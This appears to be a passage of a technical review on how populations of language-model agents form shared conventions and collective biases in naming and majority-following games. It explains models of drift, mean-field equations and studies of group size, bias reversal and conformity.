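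Even without leakage, the experimenter may have caused the agreement by awarding points for matching. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that agreement in the letter game follows largely from these payoffs, as models of convention predict. In their view, the experiment shows that language models can sustain a convention when someone gives them a stake in it, but not which conventions they would form from stakes of their own. They propose removing agents' ability to affect one another's stakes and checking whether the shared behaviour disappears.

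### Agreement without points

In March 2026, Tanaka ran a naming game that awarded no points. Each agent had to label an object called only "ref_07", choosing from a few meaningless five-character labels listed in random order. The prompt also listed the last ten labels the agent had heard. In each interaction between a speaker and a listener, the listener answered before seeing the speaker's label, then added that label to its memory. The speaker's memory did not change. Even without points, populations of GPT-4o and of Claude Haiku 4.5 moved towards a single label.

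Points are therefore not necessary for agreement. However, the prompt describes both players as repeatedly choosing a label for the same object, which may hint that the labels should match. A model could also recognise a naming game here at least as easily as in the letter game, so the experiment does not settle the dispute over training data.

Tanaka explains the agreement with a model in which each agent holds a probability for each of K labels. The speaker draws one label at random according to its probabilities. The listener then moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the label it heard:

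x_new = (1 − α) x_old + α y,

where y is 1 for that label and 0 for all others. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, every agent gives each a probability of one half, and α is 0.2. If a speaker happens to say A, the listener's probability for A rises to 0.6, which makes the listener more likely to say A when its own turn comes. The speaker could just as easily have said B, and across many runs the average share of A stays at one half. Within a single run, however, the share wanders up and down. Once it reaches zero or one it stays there, because no agent is left that would say the other label. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, the random spread of gene variants that confer no advantage.

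The randomness comes from speakers having to name one label. If they could instead transmit their full probabilities, half for A and half for B, listeners that already held those probabilities would not change them, and the population would stay undecided.

To measure progress towards agreement, Tanaka averages the agents' probabilities for each label, squares the averages and adds them up. The result, U, is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the population's average probabilities match. It equals 1/K when the population is undecided and 1 when everyone agrees. One interaction shifts the population average by α(y − x_L)/N, where x_L stands for the listener's probabilities. These shifts cancel out on average, but their squares do not, and U grows by the average squared shift. In an undecided population, the squared distance between y and x_L is 1 − 1/K, so the first interaction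 raises U on average by

ΔU = (α²/N²)(1 − 1/K).

Doubling the population therefore cuts the early drift per interaction to a quarter. If the speaker sends m independently drawn labels instead of one, the randomness partly averages out and the drift falls by a factor of m. The drift also weakens as agents become more certain. Treating all agents as if they held the same probabilities gives the approximate course of U over t interactions:

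U(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/K) exp(−α²t / (mN²)).

The time to agreement is thus proportional to mN²/α² interactions, or mN/α² population rounds. Twice as many agents need twice as many rounds.

Tanaka tested these predictions with three labels and populations of 2 to 32 agents, with five runs per size for each of the two models. With a single fitted value of α for all sizes, the formula matched the curves of U well. The early drift fell roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions before agreement rose roughly as N². In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents and ten labels, speakers sent m labels at a time, with m from one to four, and the early drift fell roughly as 1/m.

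There is less evidence on agreement times for the larger populations. Every run stopped after 30 population rounds, and Tanaka counted agreement times only from runs that ended with U at 0.9 or more, so the estimates leave out the slowest runs. According to the formula, 32 agents would take about 61 rounds to reach that level even if α had its maximum value of 1.

In the letter game, Flint Ashery and colleagues found little difference between 24 and 200 agents in the number of rounds needed to agree. Under pure drift, the larger population should need about eight times as many rounds, and even in the minimal naming game it should need about three times as many. Something must have pushed the larger populations towards one letter more steadily than chance does. A preference shared by all the copies would have this effect.

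Tanaka's model covers this case as well. If speakers lean slightly towards one of two labels, with a strength h, that label wins with a probability of about

1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α)).

When h = 0.01, an undecided agent says the favoured label 50.25 per cent of the time. With α = 0.2 and one label per message, that label wins about 60 per cent of the time among 8 agents, 77 per cent among 24, and practically always among 800. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested most of their models for a preference between two letters using 10,000 first choices, which would usually miss a preference this small. The winning label can therefore look random in a small population and still be nearly predictable in a large one.

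### When a model decides what the listener does

Tanaka assumes that a listener always moves towards what it hears. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, measured how often models depart from the listener's rule in the minimal naming game. A program keeps each agent's list of words, picks the speaker's word and makes all additions and deletions. The language model only answers yes or no when the listener receives a word. Agreement is expected here because the deletion rule is in the code, but the experiment is useful because it shows how a model's errors change the time needed to reach agreement.

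| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Word is on the listener's list | Both agents keep only this word | Missed collapse: nothing changes |
| Word is not on the list | Repaint: both agents keep only this word | Listener adds the word |

A missed collapse wastes an interaction that should have eliminated competing words. A repaint does more damage because the listener discards every word it has learned and adopts one it had never heard before. Repaints early in a game spread the population across many words, but near the end they can help, since one repaint may break a deadlock between the last two or three words.

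Some of these errors may come from the wording of the prompt, which shows the listener's words and asks, "Do we add w to the list?", where w is the speaker's word. Taken literally, the answer should be "no" if the word is already on the list and "yes" if it is new, which is the opposite of the answers counted as correct. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that a different question, such as whether the word is already on the list, could change the error rates, but they did not try one.

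The experiments used three small open-weight models, mostly in populations of 150, at temperatures from 0.05 to 2. In the table, π is the probability that the model answers yes when the word is on the list, and φ is the probability that it answers yes when the word is not.

| Model | π, from lowest to highest temperature | φ | Effect of higher temperature on time to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 1 to 0.55 | up to 0.50 early in the game | about four times longer |
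| Mistral 7B | about 1 throughout | at most about 0.15, soon zero | none |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.75 to 0.30 | at most about 0.05 | unclear |

Temperature affected each model differently. Llama 3.1 8B made more errors of both kinds as the temperature rose, and its populations took longer to agree. Mistral 7B made so few errors that temperature hardly mattered.

Phi-3 missed the fewest collapses at the lowest temperature, but its populations of 150 were also slowest to agree there. Agents accumulated as many as 34 words each, so they had far more to eliminate. At the highest temperature, the average list stayed below about four words. De Nobili and colleagues state that populations agreed at every temperature, but this seems to conflict with their own data on list lengths, which show Phi-3 at the lowest temperature still divided after 175,000 interactions. In contrast to the result for populations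 of 150, their fit across populations of 50 to 150 agents weakly suggests that agreement is slower at higher temperatures.

How many errors a population can absorb follows from a mean-field calculation for two words. Let x and y be the shares of agents that hold only A and only B, and z the share that hold both. The lead of A over B then changes according to

d(x − y)/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)(x − y).

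The leading word extends its lead if 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive and loses it if the expression is negative. The value is 2 for a listener that never errs. If the listener never repaints (φ = 0), the lead grows as long as the listener misses fewer than two thirds of the collapses. If the listener repaints half the time (φ = 0.5), that limit drops to one third. For Llama 3.1 8B at the highest temperature, the expression was not positive early in the game, which fits the model's slow start.

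Phi-3 also fell just short at the highest temperature, with a value of about −0.1, but its populations still agreed. The equation leaves out chance, which can bring 150 agents to agreement even when the average tendency is slightly against it. A much larger population of Phi-3 agents might stay divided. De Nobili and colleagues used at most 150 agents, so they could not test this. Their range of population sizes was also too narrow to show whether agreement times grow faster with population size than in the original naming game.

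## Experiments and simulations on how a group acquires a bias

If every copy of a model leans slightly towards one word, that lean can determine which word a large population adopts. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that groups also favour one word when the copies show no detectable lean. In the letter game with two letters, Q and M, they compared each model's first choices with the letters that won in 40 runs.

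| Model | Share of first choices that were M | Runs won by M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from an even split. The group results for the two Llama 3 models and Llama 2 are far too lopsided to be due to chance, but the split for Claude could be. Flint Ashery and colleagues also report a collective bias for other pairs of names, but one of these results, a 24 to 16 win for F over J with Llama 3, is also well within the range of chance.

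A preference too small to detect could explain some of this. If the 50.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 were a real preference that persisted whatever the agent remembered, Tanaka's formula, with α at 0.2, predicts that M would win about 98 per cent of runs. Evenly split first choices are therefore not enough to show that interaction created the bias. Llama 3 provides stronger evidence, because its first choices leaned slightly towards Q and M still won every run. The most direct evidence comes from how Llama 3.1 responds to particular memories.

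### Unequal responses to mirror-image memories

A model that treated the letters Q and M alike would pick M after any given memory as often as it picked Q after the same memory with the two letters swapped. Flint Ashery and colleagues recorded Llama 3.1's choices in its first three interactions and found that it came close to this standard at first and then departed from it.

At its second interaction, an agent has one of four memories, all about equally likely. The probability that it picks M is 0.990 if both agents played M, 0.003 if both played Q, 0.951 if it played Q and its partner played M, and 0.005 if it played M and its partner played Q. The average is 0.487, which is not statistically different from 0.5.

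The model nearly always repeats a letter that matched and drops one that didn't, so only eight of the sixteen possible memories are common by the third interaction. These eight form four mirror-image pairs.

| Last two interactions | Chance of picking M | Chance of picking Q after the mirror image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played M and met Q, then played Q and met M | 0.848 | 0.451 | 0.397 |
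| Matched on Q, then played Q and met M | 0.936 | 0.841 | 0.095 |
| Matched on M twice | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Played Q and met M, then matched on M | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

For a model that treated the letters alike, every difference would be zero, and the average chance of picking M over the eight memories would be one half. The actual average is

1/2 + (0.397 + 0.095 + 0.010 + 0.004) / 8 = 0.563.

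Almost four fifths of the bias toward M comes from agents that have failed twice. An agent that failed with M and then with Q goes back to M 85 per cent of the time, while an agent that failed with Q and then with M goes back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Most of the rest comes from agents that matched once and then failed, which give up Q more readily than M. Agents whose last interaction was a match hardly contribute, since they repeat whichever letter they used.

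Matching then strengthens the bias towards M. If two agents each pick M with probability 0.563, they match on M with probability 0.563², or 0.317, and on Q with probability 0.437², or 0.191. So M accounts for 56 per cent of the choices but 62 per cent of the matches, and an agent that has just matched almost always repeats its letter. The effect is larger in a real run because pairing is random, so some agents are on their fifth or sixth interaction when others are on their third. The more experienced agents favour M more strongly, so their partners meet M more often than these figures assume.

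This calculation explains how a population can lean towards M when its members start with no preference, but it doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 responds to a double failure as it does. One possible cause is fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the exercise with the version of Llama 3.1 without this training. Because that version already preferred Q, they drew random six-character strings until they found a pair that it chose almost equally often. By the second interaction it picked one string 63 per cent of the time, averaged over the possible memories.

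A model can therefore respond unevenly without fine-tuning, but the mechanism looks different. The untuned model barely follows its record. After matching on the less favoured string, it repeats that string only 47 per cent of the time. Instead, it has a general lean towards the other string that appears once there is any history. The test covered only one pair of strings and did not involve populations, so whether such agents would ever agree remains unknown.

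In their reply about data leakage, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the strength and direction of collective bias differ between models, and they take this as evidence against a script learned in training. The differences are evidence against a single script common to all models, but each model had its own training, and a quirk such as the response to a double failure must come from that training.

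### Replacing the model with a table

To learn how a group's size affects its bias, researchers have to run many large populations. Twenty population rounds among 10,000 agents require 400,000 choices, and reliably estimating how often each word wins takes hundreds of such runs. In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, Flint and colleagues avoided this computation by extracting each model's policy in four steps. A policy is a table of the probabilities with which the model picks each word in every possible memory state.

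1. Write the prompt for one memory state, with a fixed format for the answer, so that the chosen word always comes at a known position.
2. Have the model compute its scores for every token that could come at that position.
3. Keep the scores of the two permitted words and convert them into two probabilities that add up to one, at a temperature of 0.5.
4. Repeat for all 1,365 memory states.

In a simulation, each agent looks up the row for its current memory and draws a word with the probability listed there. The program then updates both agents' memories as in the live game, without calling the model again. Quadir said in a statement from City St George's, University of London, that population sizes ranged from two agents to a million.

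Flint and colleagues checked the tables in two ways. First, they had Microsoft's Phi-4 write 1,000 complete answers in each of the 64 possible states of a full memory, using the words "his" and "her" and a memory of three interactions. The word frequencies differed significantly from the table at the 5 per cent level in four states, and about three would be expected to differ by chance. Second, they ran live populations of Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 at several sizes, and each word won about as often as in the simulations.

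Those checks did not include the other two models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The extraction is more doubtful for QwQ, because QwQ is a reasoning model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers, and the extraction takes its answer before it has written anything. For every model, step 3 also hides any probability given to a refusal or a third word. Even if that were most of the probability, the table would still contain two probabilities adding up to one.

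### Amplification, creation and reversal

Once they had the tables, Flint and colleagues replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning. They took the pairs from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentences for testing whether a model favours stereotypes. According to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, which reuses the tables, the pairs concern gender, age, race, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. They include "man" and "woman", "old" and "young", and "Black" and "White". For each pair and each of the four models, the researchers ran 1,000 populations of 24 agents.

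They compared the winning words with the choices of agents with empty memories. The tables give exact probabilities, so the individual preferences have no sampling error. They counted a model as neutral between two words if its first choice was within roughly 0.7 percentage points of an even split. Interaction changed the individual preference in three ways, each of which occurred in both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

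| Effect | Words | First choice of a single agent | Word that groups of 24 favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | American, Mexican | leans towards "Mexican" | "Mexican", more strongly |
| Creation | White, African | even | "African" |
| Reversal | straight, gay | leans towards "straight" | "gay" |

Older theory predicts that a population amplifies its members' bias. If agents in the minimal naming game prefer one of two words whenever they hold both, the population adopts that word more often than the preference alone would suggest. But the preference does not depend on an agent's history, so a population of neutral agents is equally likely to adopt either word, and a population never systematically adopts the word its members like less. Flint and colleagues knew of no standard model of this family in which neutral agents had produced a collective bias (creation) or a population had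 come to favor the word its members like less (reversal).

Reversal can happen because an agent's first choice doesn't determine its later ones. The agent uses the empty-memory row of its table only once, and the rows it uses afterwards can favour the other word. A small reversal also occurred in the two-letter game with Llama 3, whose first choices leaned towards Q.

The models differed more in groups than as individuals. Single QwQ agents were close to neutral on every word pair, yet QwQ groups ranged from choosing each word about equally often across runs to strongly favouring one. Single GPT-4o agents were also nearly neutral, and groups of 24 showed only mild effects. Llama 3.1 groups chose the same word in almost every run. Phi-4 came closest to the naming game with a fixed preference, but departed from it strongly on five of the eleven pairs. With "her" and "his", single agents of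 all four models had nearly identical tendencies, yet groups of QwQ and Phi-4 favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 favoured "his".

### Why size matters

A group of 24 is only one point on a curve. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", Flint and colleagues found the following.

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

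For every combination of model and words where the population can agree at all, the same word wins every run once the population is large enough. The size required varies widely. Two agents are enough with Llama 3.1 and the words "short" and "tall", while with QwQ and "Black" and "White" the outcome remains partly random up to about 10,000 agents.

Group size can also change the direction of a bias. Groups of up to five Llama 3.1 agents follow their members' preference for "straight", but the reversal to "gay" begins at six.

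Small groups are unpredictable because of chance. Suppose N neutral agents each make one choice. The share that picks "White" will be about one half, with a typical error of 1/(2√N), which is 16 percentage points for 10 agents, 5 points for 100 and 1.6 points for 1,000. Suppose also that the model's responses pull the population towards "African" unless the early share of "White" exceeds some boundary. A few chance choices can push the share past that boundary in a group of 10, but practically never in a group of 1,000.

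As a rough estimate, if the boundary were at 60 per cent, errors of this size would push 26 per cent of the groups of 10 across it, 2 per cent of the groups of 100 and none of the groups of 1,000. In the simulations, "White" won in 28, 2 and 0 per cent of runs at those sizes. The 60 per cent figure was chosen to fit these results, and a single boundary is a crude summary of a population with 1,365 kinds of member, but the estimate shows that a weak bias can become a certainty as the group grows, without any change in the agents.

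The time populations take to agree fits this account. In the simulations of Flint and colleagues, small groups settled on either word within a few population rounds, because one or two lucky matches filled most of the memories. The outcome therefore depended heavily on the first choices, which is why the smallest Llama 3.1 groups kept their members' preference for "straight". In groups of intermediate size, some runs still reached agreement quickly, while others stayed mixed for a long time before drifting to the strong word. The most common time to agreement grew with the logarithm of the population size. In still larger groups, runs that ended on the weak word took longer than the others, and as size increased further, no runs ended on it.

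Tanaka independently found the same change from chance to certainty in a game without points, where GPT-4o agents had to call an object either "Dog" or "Cat". The winning word varied from run to run among 8 agents but was always "Cat" among 800. The constant lean in Tanaka's formula can account for this but not for Llama 3.1 and "straight", because under the formula the favoured word wins more than half the time at every population size. Explaining a bias that changes direction at six agents requires a model in which an agent's lean depends on the contents of its memory.

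### The mean-field theory

In an infinitely large population chance averages out altogether, and the table alone determines the result. Flint and colleagues treat the memory states like chemical species that change when two of them meet. Let x_k be the share of agents in memory state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

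dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where one unit of time is one interaction per agent on average. The first term removes agents from state k, since every interaction rewrites the memory. The double sum adds up all the meetings that put an agent into state k.

The probabilities P_k follow from the extracted policy. Let q(i) be the probability that an agent in state i picks word A rather than word B. When agents in states i and j meet, both pick A with probability q(i)q(j), only the first does with probability q(i)(1 − q(j)), only the second does with probability (1 − q(i))q(j), and neither does with probability (1 − q(i))(1 − q(j)). Each outcome adds a different pair of words to the first agent's memory and so leads to a different state k. P_k(i, j) is the probability of the outcome that leads to k, or zero if none does.

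A shorter memory makes the equation easy to solve by hand. Suppose Llama 3.1 agents in the letter game remembered only their last interaction, and let p be the share of choices that are M. Partners choose independently, so a share p² of the agents remember a match on M, (1 − p)² remember a match on Q, and p(1 − p) remember each kind of mismatch. With the probabilities that Llama 3.1 showed at its second interaction, the share of M in the next choice is

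p_next = 0.990 p² + 0.003 (1 − p)² + (0.951 + 0.005) p(1 − p).

A population stops changing when p_next equals p, which between zero and one happens only at about 0.06. Starting from an even split, these agents would drift towards Q until only 6 per cent of choices were M. But real Llama 3.1 agents, which remembered five interactions, chose M in all 40 runs. Flint Ashery and colleagues similarly warn that a forecast based on the model's responses at the second interaction would predict the wrong winner. The direction of a collective bias can therefore depend on how much the agents remember, as well as on which model they run.

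With a memory of five, the fixed points, or resting points, are usually the two states of full agreement, in which every agent's memory contains the same word ten times. Full agreement on a word is a fixed point only if the model always repeats the word when its memory contains nothing else. Even then, the agreement might not survive a small disturbance.

To test this, Flint and colleagues suppose that a tiny share ε_i of the agents is in each other state i, while the rest are in the agreed state n. Meetings between two deviating agents are then too rare to matter, and for every state k other than n the equation reduces to

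dε_k/dt = −ε_k + Σ_{i≠n} ε_i [P_k(i, n) + P_k(n, i)].

The two probabilities in the brackets are for the deviating agent and its partner. The partner's matters because when an agent says the wrong word, the mismatch stays in its partner's memory for five interactions, so one deviating memory can become two. Deviations eventually grow or shrink in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of this system. Agreement on the word is stable if λ is negative, but if λ is positive, the population leaves that agreement after the slightest disturbance.

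For Llama 3.1 with "White" and "African", λ is −0.45 at agreement on "African" and +0.43 at agreement on "White". In a population that agreed on "White", the number of deviating agents would double about every 1.6 interactions per agent, so only agreement on "African" can last. For GPT-4o with the same words, both values are negative (−0.92 and −0.62), so either word would last if the population already used it.

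The second situation, in which both agreements are stable, is much more common. Flint and colleagues list eigenvalues for 44 combinations of model and word pair, and both agreements are stable in 32 of them, including every pair for GPT-4o and Phi-4. The winner then depends on the basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which a population ends at a given convention. All these populations start with every memory empty, and without chance each can follow only one path from there. The strong word is the one whose basin contains that starting state. The starting state can be decisive even for two agents. With Llama 3.1 and the words "short" and "tall", both agreements are stable, yet two agents always reach the same one.

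Chance can affect the outcome when it can push a population out of the basin where it starts. If the starting point is near the border, as the QwQ results for "Black" and "White" suggest, it takes thousands of agents to make the outcome certain. By the same reasoning, a population that has already agreed on the weak word may be easier to switch to the other word than one that has agreed on the strong word. Experiments with committed minorities can test this.

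### Pairs that never agree

Large populations reach agreement in all but two of the 44 combinations, both of which involve Llama 3.1. With "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so the population moves away from it and stays mixed. With "old" and "young", agreement on "young" is unstable, and the eigenvalue for "old" is practically zero, so the population has almost no tendency to move towards agreement on "old". Small populations can still agree by chance, but Flint and colleagues found that fewer and fewer runs did so as the population grew beyond a certain size.

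The earlier simulations stopped after 1,000 population rounds, so the populations that failed to agree might only have been slow. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) largely rules this out. It runs populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents for up to 100,000 rounds, and the same two pairs still fail to agree when any agent can meet any other. Limiting who meets whom restores agreement for one of them. In the other 42 combinations, every run reaches agreement.

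QwQ with the words "husband" and "wife" is a milder exception. Agreement on the strong word is stable, while agreement on the weak word has an eigenvalue very close to zero. Large populations reliably agree on the strong word. A few small populations drift towards the weak word by chance but don't settle on it.

The theory thus explains both the failures and the successes using only the extracted tables. It can't predict which words will cause trouble for which model until someone has extracted that model's table.

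### How far the results carry

Flint and colleagues report that amplification, creation and reversal all persist when they change the temperature, the memory length, or the balance between the reward for a match and the penalty for a mismatch. They also tried a version in which agents give brief reasons for their choices and remember the reasons they hear. Groups of neutral agents still acquired a bias, which still grew with group size. It is unknown whether reversal also persists, because this version takes too much computation to run at many group sizes.

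Every population chose between only two words, although real conventions often have many rivals. The two-letter analysis shows how much can depend on a few memory states, and with ten words there are far too many states to tabulate. All agents in a population were copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025 and disagree with one another about "her" and "his", so there is little reason to expect the models of late 2026 to share their particular biases. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because it needs only a model that responds unequally to mirror-image records.

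The prompt doesn't connect the words to anything, and an agent earns points only for picking the same word as its partner, so a population that settles on "gay" has not expressed a view about gay people. Flint and colleagues therefore use "misalignment" to mean the gap between what single agents choose and what groups choose, not a departure from human values. They suggest that the individual preferences come from patterns in the training text, later safety training, and the wording of the prompt, but they can't separate these influences.

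The tables also do not show how the same models would behave in a real task. A model that must answer with one of two words, and cannot object, ask questions or explain itself first, may behave quite differently when it screens job applications with other agents or drafts a report. Some evidence suggests that groups can also shift in freer settings in ways that single-model tests miss. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes simulated discussions in which agents that began with the same political stance moved away from it. But changing opinions in conversation is a different process from agreeing on a word, and nobody has yet shown that a model's table for word choice predicts its behaviour in a discussion.

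## Experiments in which each agent sees the whole group's opinion

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) tests agents that see every other agent's current choice, whereas agents in the letter game know only about their own last few meetings. Each agent supports one of two options with meaningless names, k and z. At each step, the program draws one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents with the option each one supports, and asks which option it wants to support. The answer replaces the agent's previous choice. Agents earn no points, remember nothing from earlier steps and are not shown their own current choice. The prompt calls the other agents "friends" but contains no instruction to agree with them.

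De Marzo and colleagues propose that AI agents coordinate by following the majority. They first posted the study in 2024, and *Science Advances* published it in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

### The majority force

Call the two options A and B. A single number then describes the state of the group, the lead of A over B as a share of all N agents:

m = (N_A − N_B) / N.

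Here N_A agents support A and N_B support B. An even split gives m = 0, unanimity gives 1 or −1, and a 60 to 40 split gives 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often each model chose option A at different values of m and fitted the curve

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The fitted number β is the majority force. At β = 0 an agent in effect tosses a coin, and at very large β it always joins the majority. In groups of 50, the curve was a good fit for nine of the ten models, which came from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaned slightly against small majorities.

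The same curve follows from a simple assumption about odds. Suppose that each agent that switches from B to A multiplies the odds of the next agent picking A by the same factor. The odds are then an exponential function of m. If an even split gives even odds, they can be written as exp(2βm), and the probability of A is

exp(2βm) / [1 + exp(2βm)] = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)].

With 50 agents and β = 1.5, one switch raises the odds by about 13 per cent. A model's temperature does not seem to determine β, although the formula for temperature has the same exponential form. If it did, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 would cut β to a fifth, but De Marzo and colleagues saw no substantial change. Much of the randomness may instead come from the lists, since two lists with the same m can differ in their names and order.

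Whether a majority grows depends on β. Suppose 60 per cent of a group supports A. An agent with β = 0.5 picks A 55 per cent of the time, so updates pull the group back towards an even split. An agent with β = 1.5 picks A 65 per cent of the time, so the majority grows. In general, m rises by 2/N when a supporter of B switches to A and falls by 2/N in the reverse case. If one unit of time is N updates, or one per agent on average, the average change is

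dm/dt = (1 − m) P(m) − (1 + m) [1 − P(m)] = tanh(βm) − m.

Near an even split, tanh(βm) ≈ βm, so dm/dt ≈ (β − 1)m. If β is below 1, any lead shrinks and the group hovers around an even split. If β is above 1, a chance lead grows until it settles where m = tanh(βm).

A group at such a resting point is ordered but not unanimous. At β = 1.5 it rests at m = 0.86, with 93 per cent of agents on one side. For larger β, the average number of dissenters is roughly N · exp(−2β). Unanimity comes easily only once this number falls to about one, which happens at

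β = ½ ln N.

The required β is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below this threshold, the group becomes unanimous only if all the dissenters happen to switch to the majority opinion at the same time, and the expected time to unanimity grows exponentially with the number of agents. Above it, that time grows only logarithmically.

### Agreement among up to 1,000 agents

De Marzo and colleagues ran 20 simulations for each of five models, starting with groups of 50 agents split evenly and letting each agent update its opinion ten times on average. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in every run, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it before the runs ended.

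For most models, β fell as the group size N grew, so it drops below ½ ln N at a critical size. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above ½ ln N at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. In another simulation, they began with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and split any group that failed to agree into its two camps. The groups kept splitting until they were small, and one group of 25 agreed quickly.

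The evidence for the largest groups is limited. The time to agreement at 1,000 agents comes from a single run with GPT-4 Turbo, and the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is based on its measured β.

Critical size rose steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. No people took part in the experiment, but the University of Konstanz's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, concludes that language models are better than people at reaching a shared solution. It compares the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly maintain relationships. Human groups do much more than read lists of choices. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) points out that they coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and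 shared goals.

The letter game is a more informative comparison, because Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested Llama 3 70B. Their populations of 200 agreed in about as many rounds as smaller ones, whereas agents that see the whole group have trouble agreeing in groups larger than about 30. Seeing more of the group evidently does not make agreement easier. A likely reason for the difference is that each agent's memory in the letter game holds five interactions however large the population is, so its task stays the same, while the prompt in the list experiment grows with the group.

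### Whether larger groups weaken the majority force

A later study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), found instead that β stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. It tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. The study used newer models, a different prompt and options with real content, any of which could explain the difference from the earlier result.

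In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) gave six models the prompt from the earlier study. β still fell for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, but stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority almost perfectly at every size. The apparent conflict therefore comes mainly from the choice of models.

Itkin attributes the fall in β to the step in which the model turns a long list into a count. When the prompt also stated the totals, β no longer fell for GPT-4o. But an inability to count cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also showed no fall when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common. De Marzo and colleagues had also found that their models identified the more frequent letter in a list of 501 about as well as in a list of 51. The older models seem able to count, but do not make full use of the count when the prompt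 asks which opinion they want to support. Stating the totals may have helped by making the majority easier to notice.

A steady β does not guarantee unanimity. At β = 1.9, a group of any size can keep a majority of about 97 per cent, but unanimity requires a β of ½ ln N, which passes 1.9 at about 45 agents. Itkin defines the critical size as the size at which β falls to 1, where even a lasting majority becomes impossible, and so describes it as infinite for DeepSeek's model. By the stricter standard of De Marzo and colleagues, the same model would have a critical size of about 45.

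### What the full list builds into the result

Agreement in these experiments is not emergent in the strict sense that Flint Ashery and colleagues use, because the agents see the state of the group. Every agent reads nearly the same list, which prevents local conventions from forming and lets a small lead influence everyone at once. Agents have no record of past success that could make them keep a choice, and they do not see what they chose last. Because k and z mean nothing, the count is almost the only information in the prompt that could favour one over the other.

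The match with physics is also partly a result of the design. In AlphaGalileo, De Marzo expresses surprise at how precisely the models followed a law that physicists use for magnets. In that theory, the Curie–Weiss model, each atom responds to the average of all the others, just as each agent here responds to m. Any large population built this way follows an equation for m alone, apart from chance fluctuations that shrink as 1/√N. The experiments do establish the shape of the response curve and the value of β. But other S-shaped curves would also produce a threshold, and one number isn't enough to describe agents that exchange arguments.

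### Groups that keep the option they disfavour

In the 1,000-agent study, the program swapped the names k and z at random so that any preference for one letter cancelled out. The misalignment study left preferences in place. De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and a few trivial, such as "pizza" and "pasta". They fitted the rule

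P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where h is the bias. It works like a shift in the tally. With h = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split behaves as an unbiased agent would if it saw 55 per cent support for A.

The researchers ran groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents on the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the groups always moved towards "gender self-identification". When 90 per cent of agents started on "biological sex classification", almost every group stayed there, while smaller initial majorities for it led to mixed results. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model always moved to "renewable energy", whatever the starting split. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents always returned to "gender self-identification".

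De Marzo and colleagues call it collective misalignment when a group settles on the option opposite to its bias. They apply the term to choices about pizza as well as policy, so it does not imply that the chosen option is harmful. They also describe the agents as individually aligned, but they did not ask any agent for its opinion in isolation. They inferred h from prompts that listed a group's opinions, and the size of h tended to shrink as groups grew. The experiments therefore show that groups can get stuck on an option they would not have reached from an even split, but they did not test whether each member would reject that option on its own.

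The rule predicts when a group can get stuck. A resting point must satisfy m = tanh[β(m + h)]. One on the disfavoured side exists only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This limit is about 0.14 at β = 1.5, 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3. The more strongly agents follow the majority, the stronger the bias that a majority can override.

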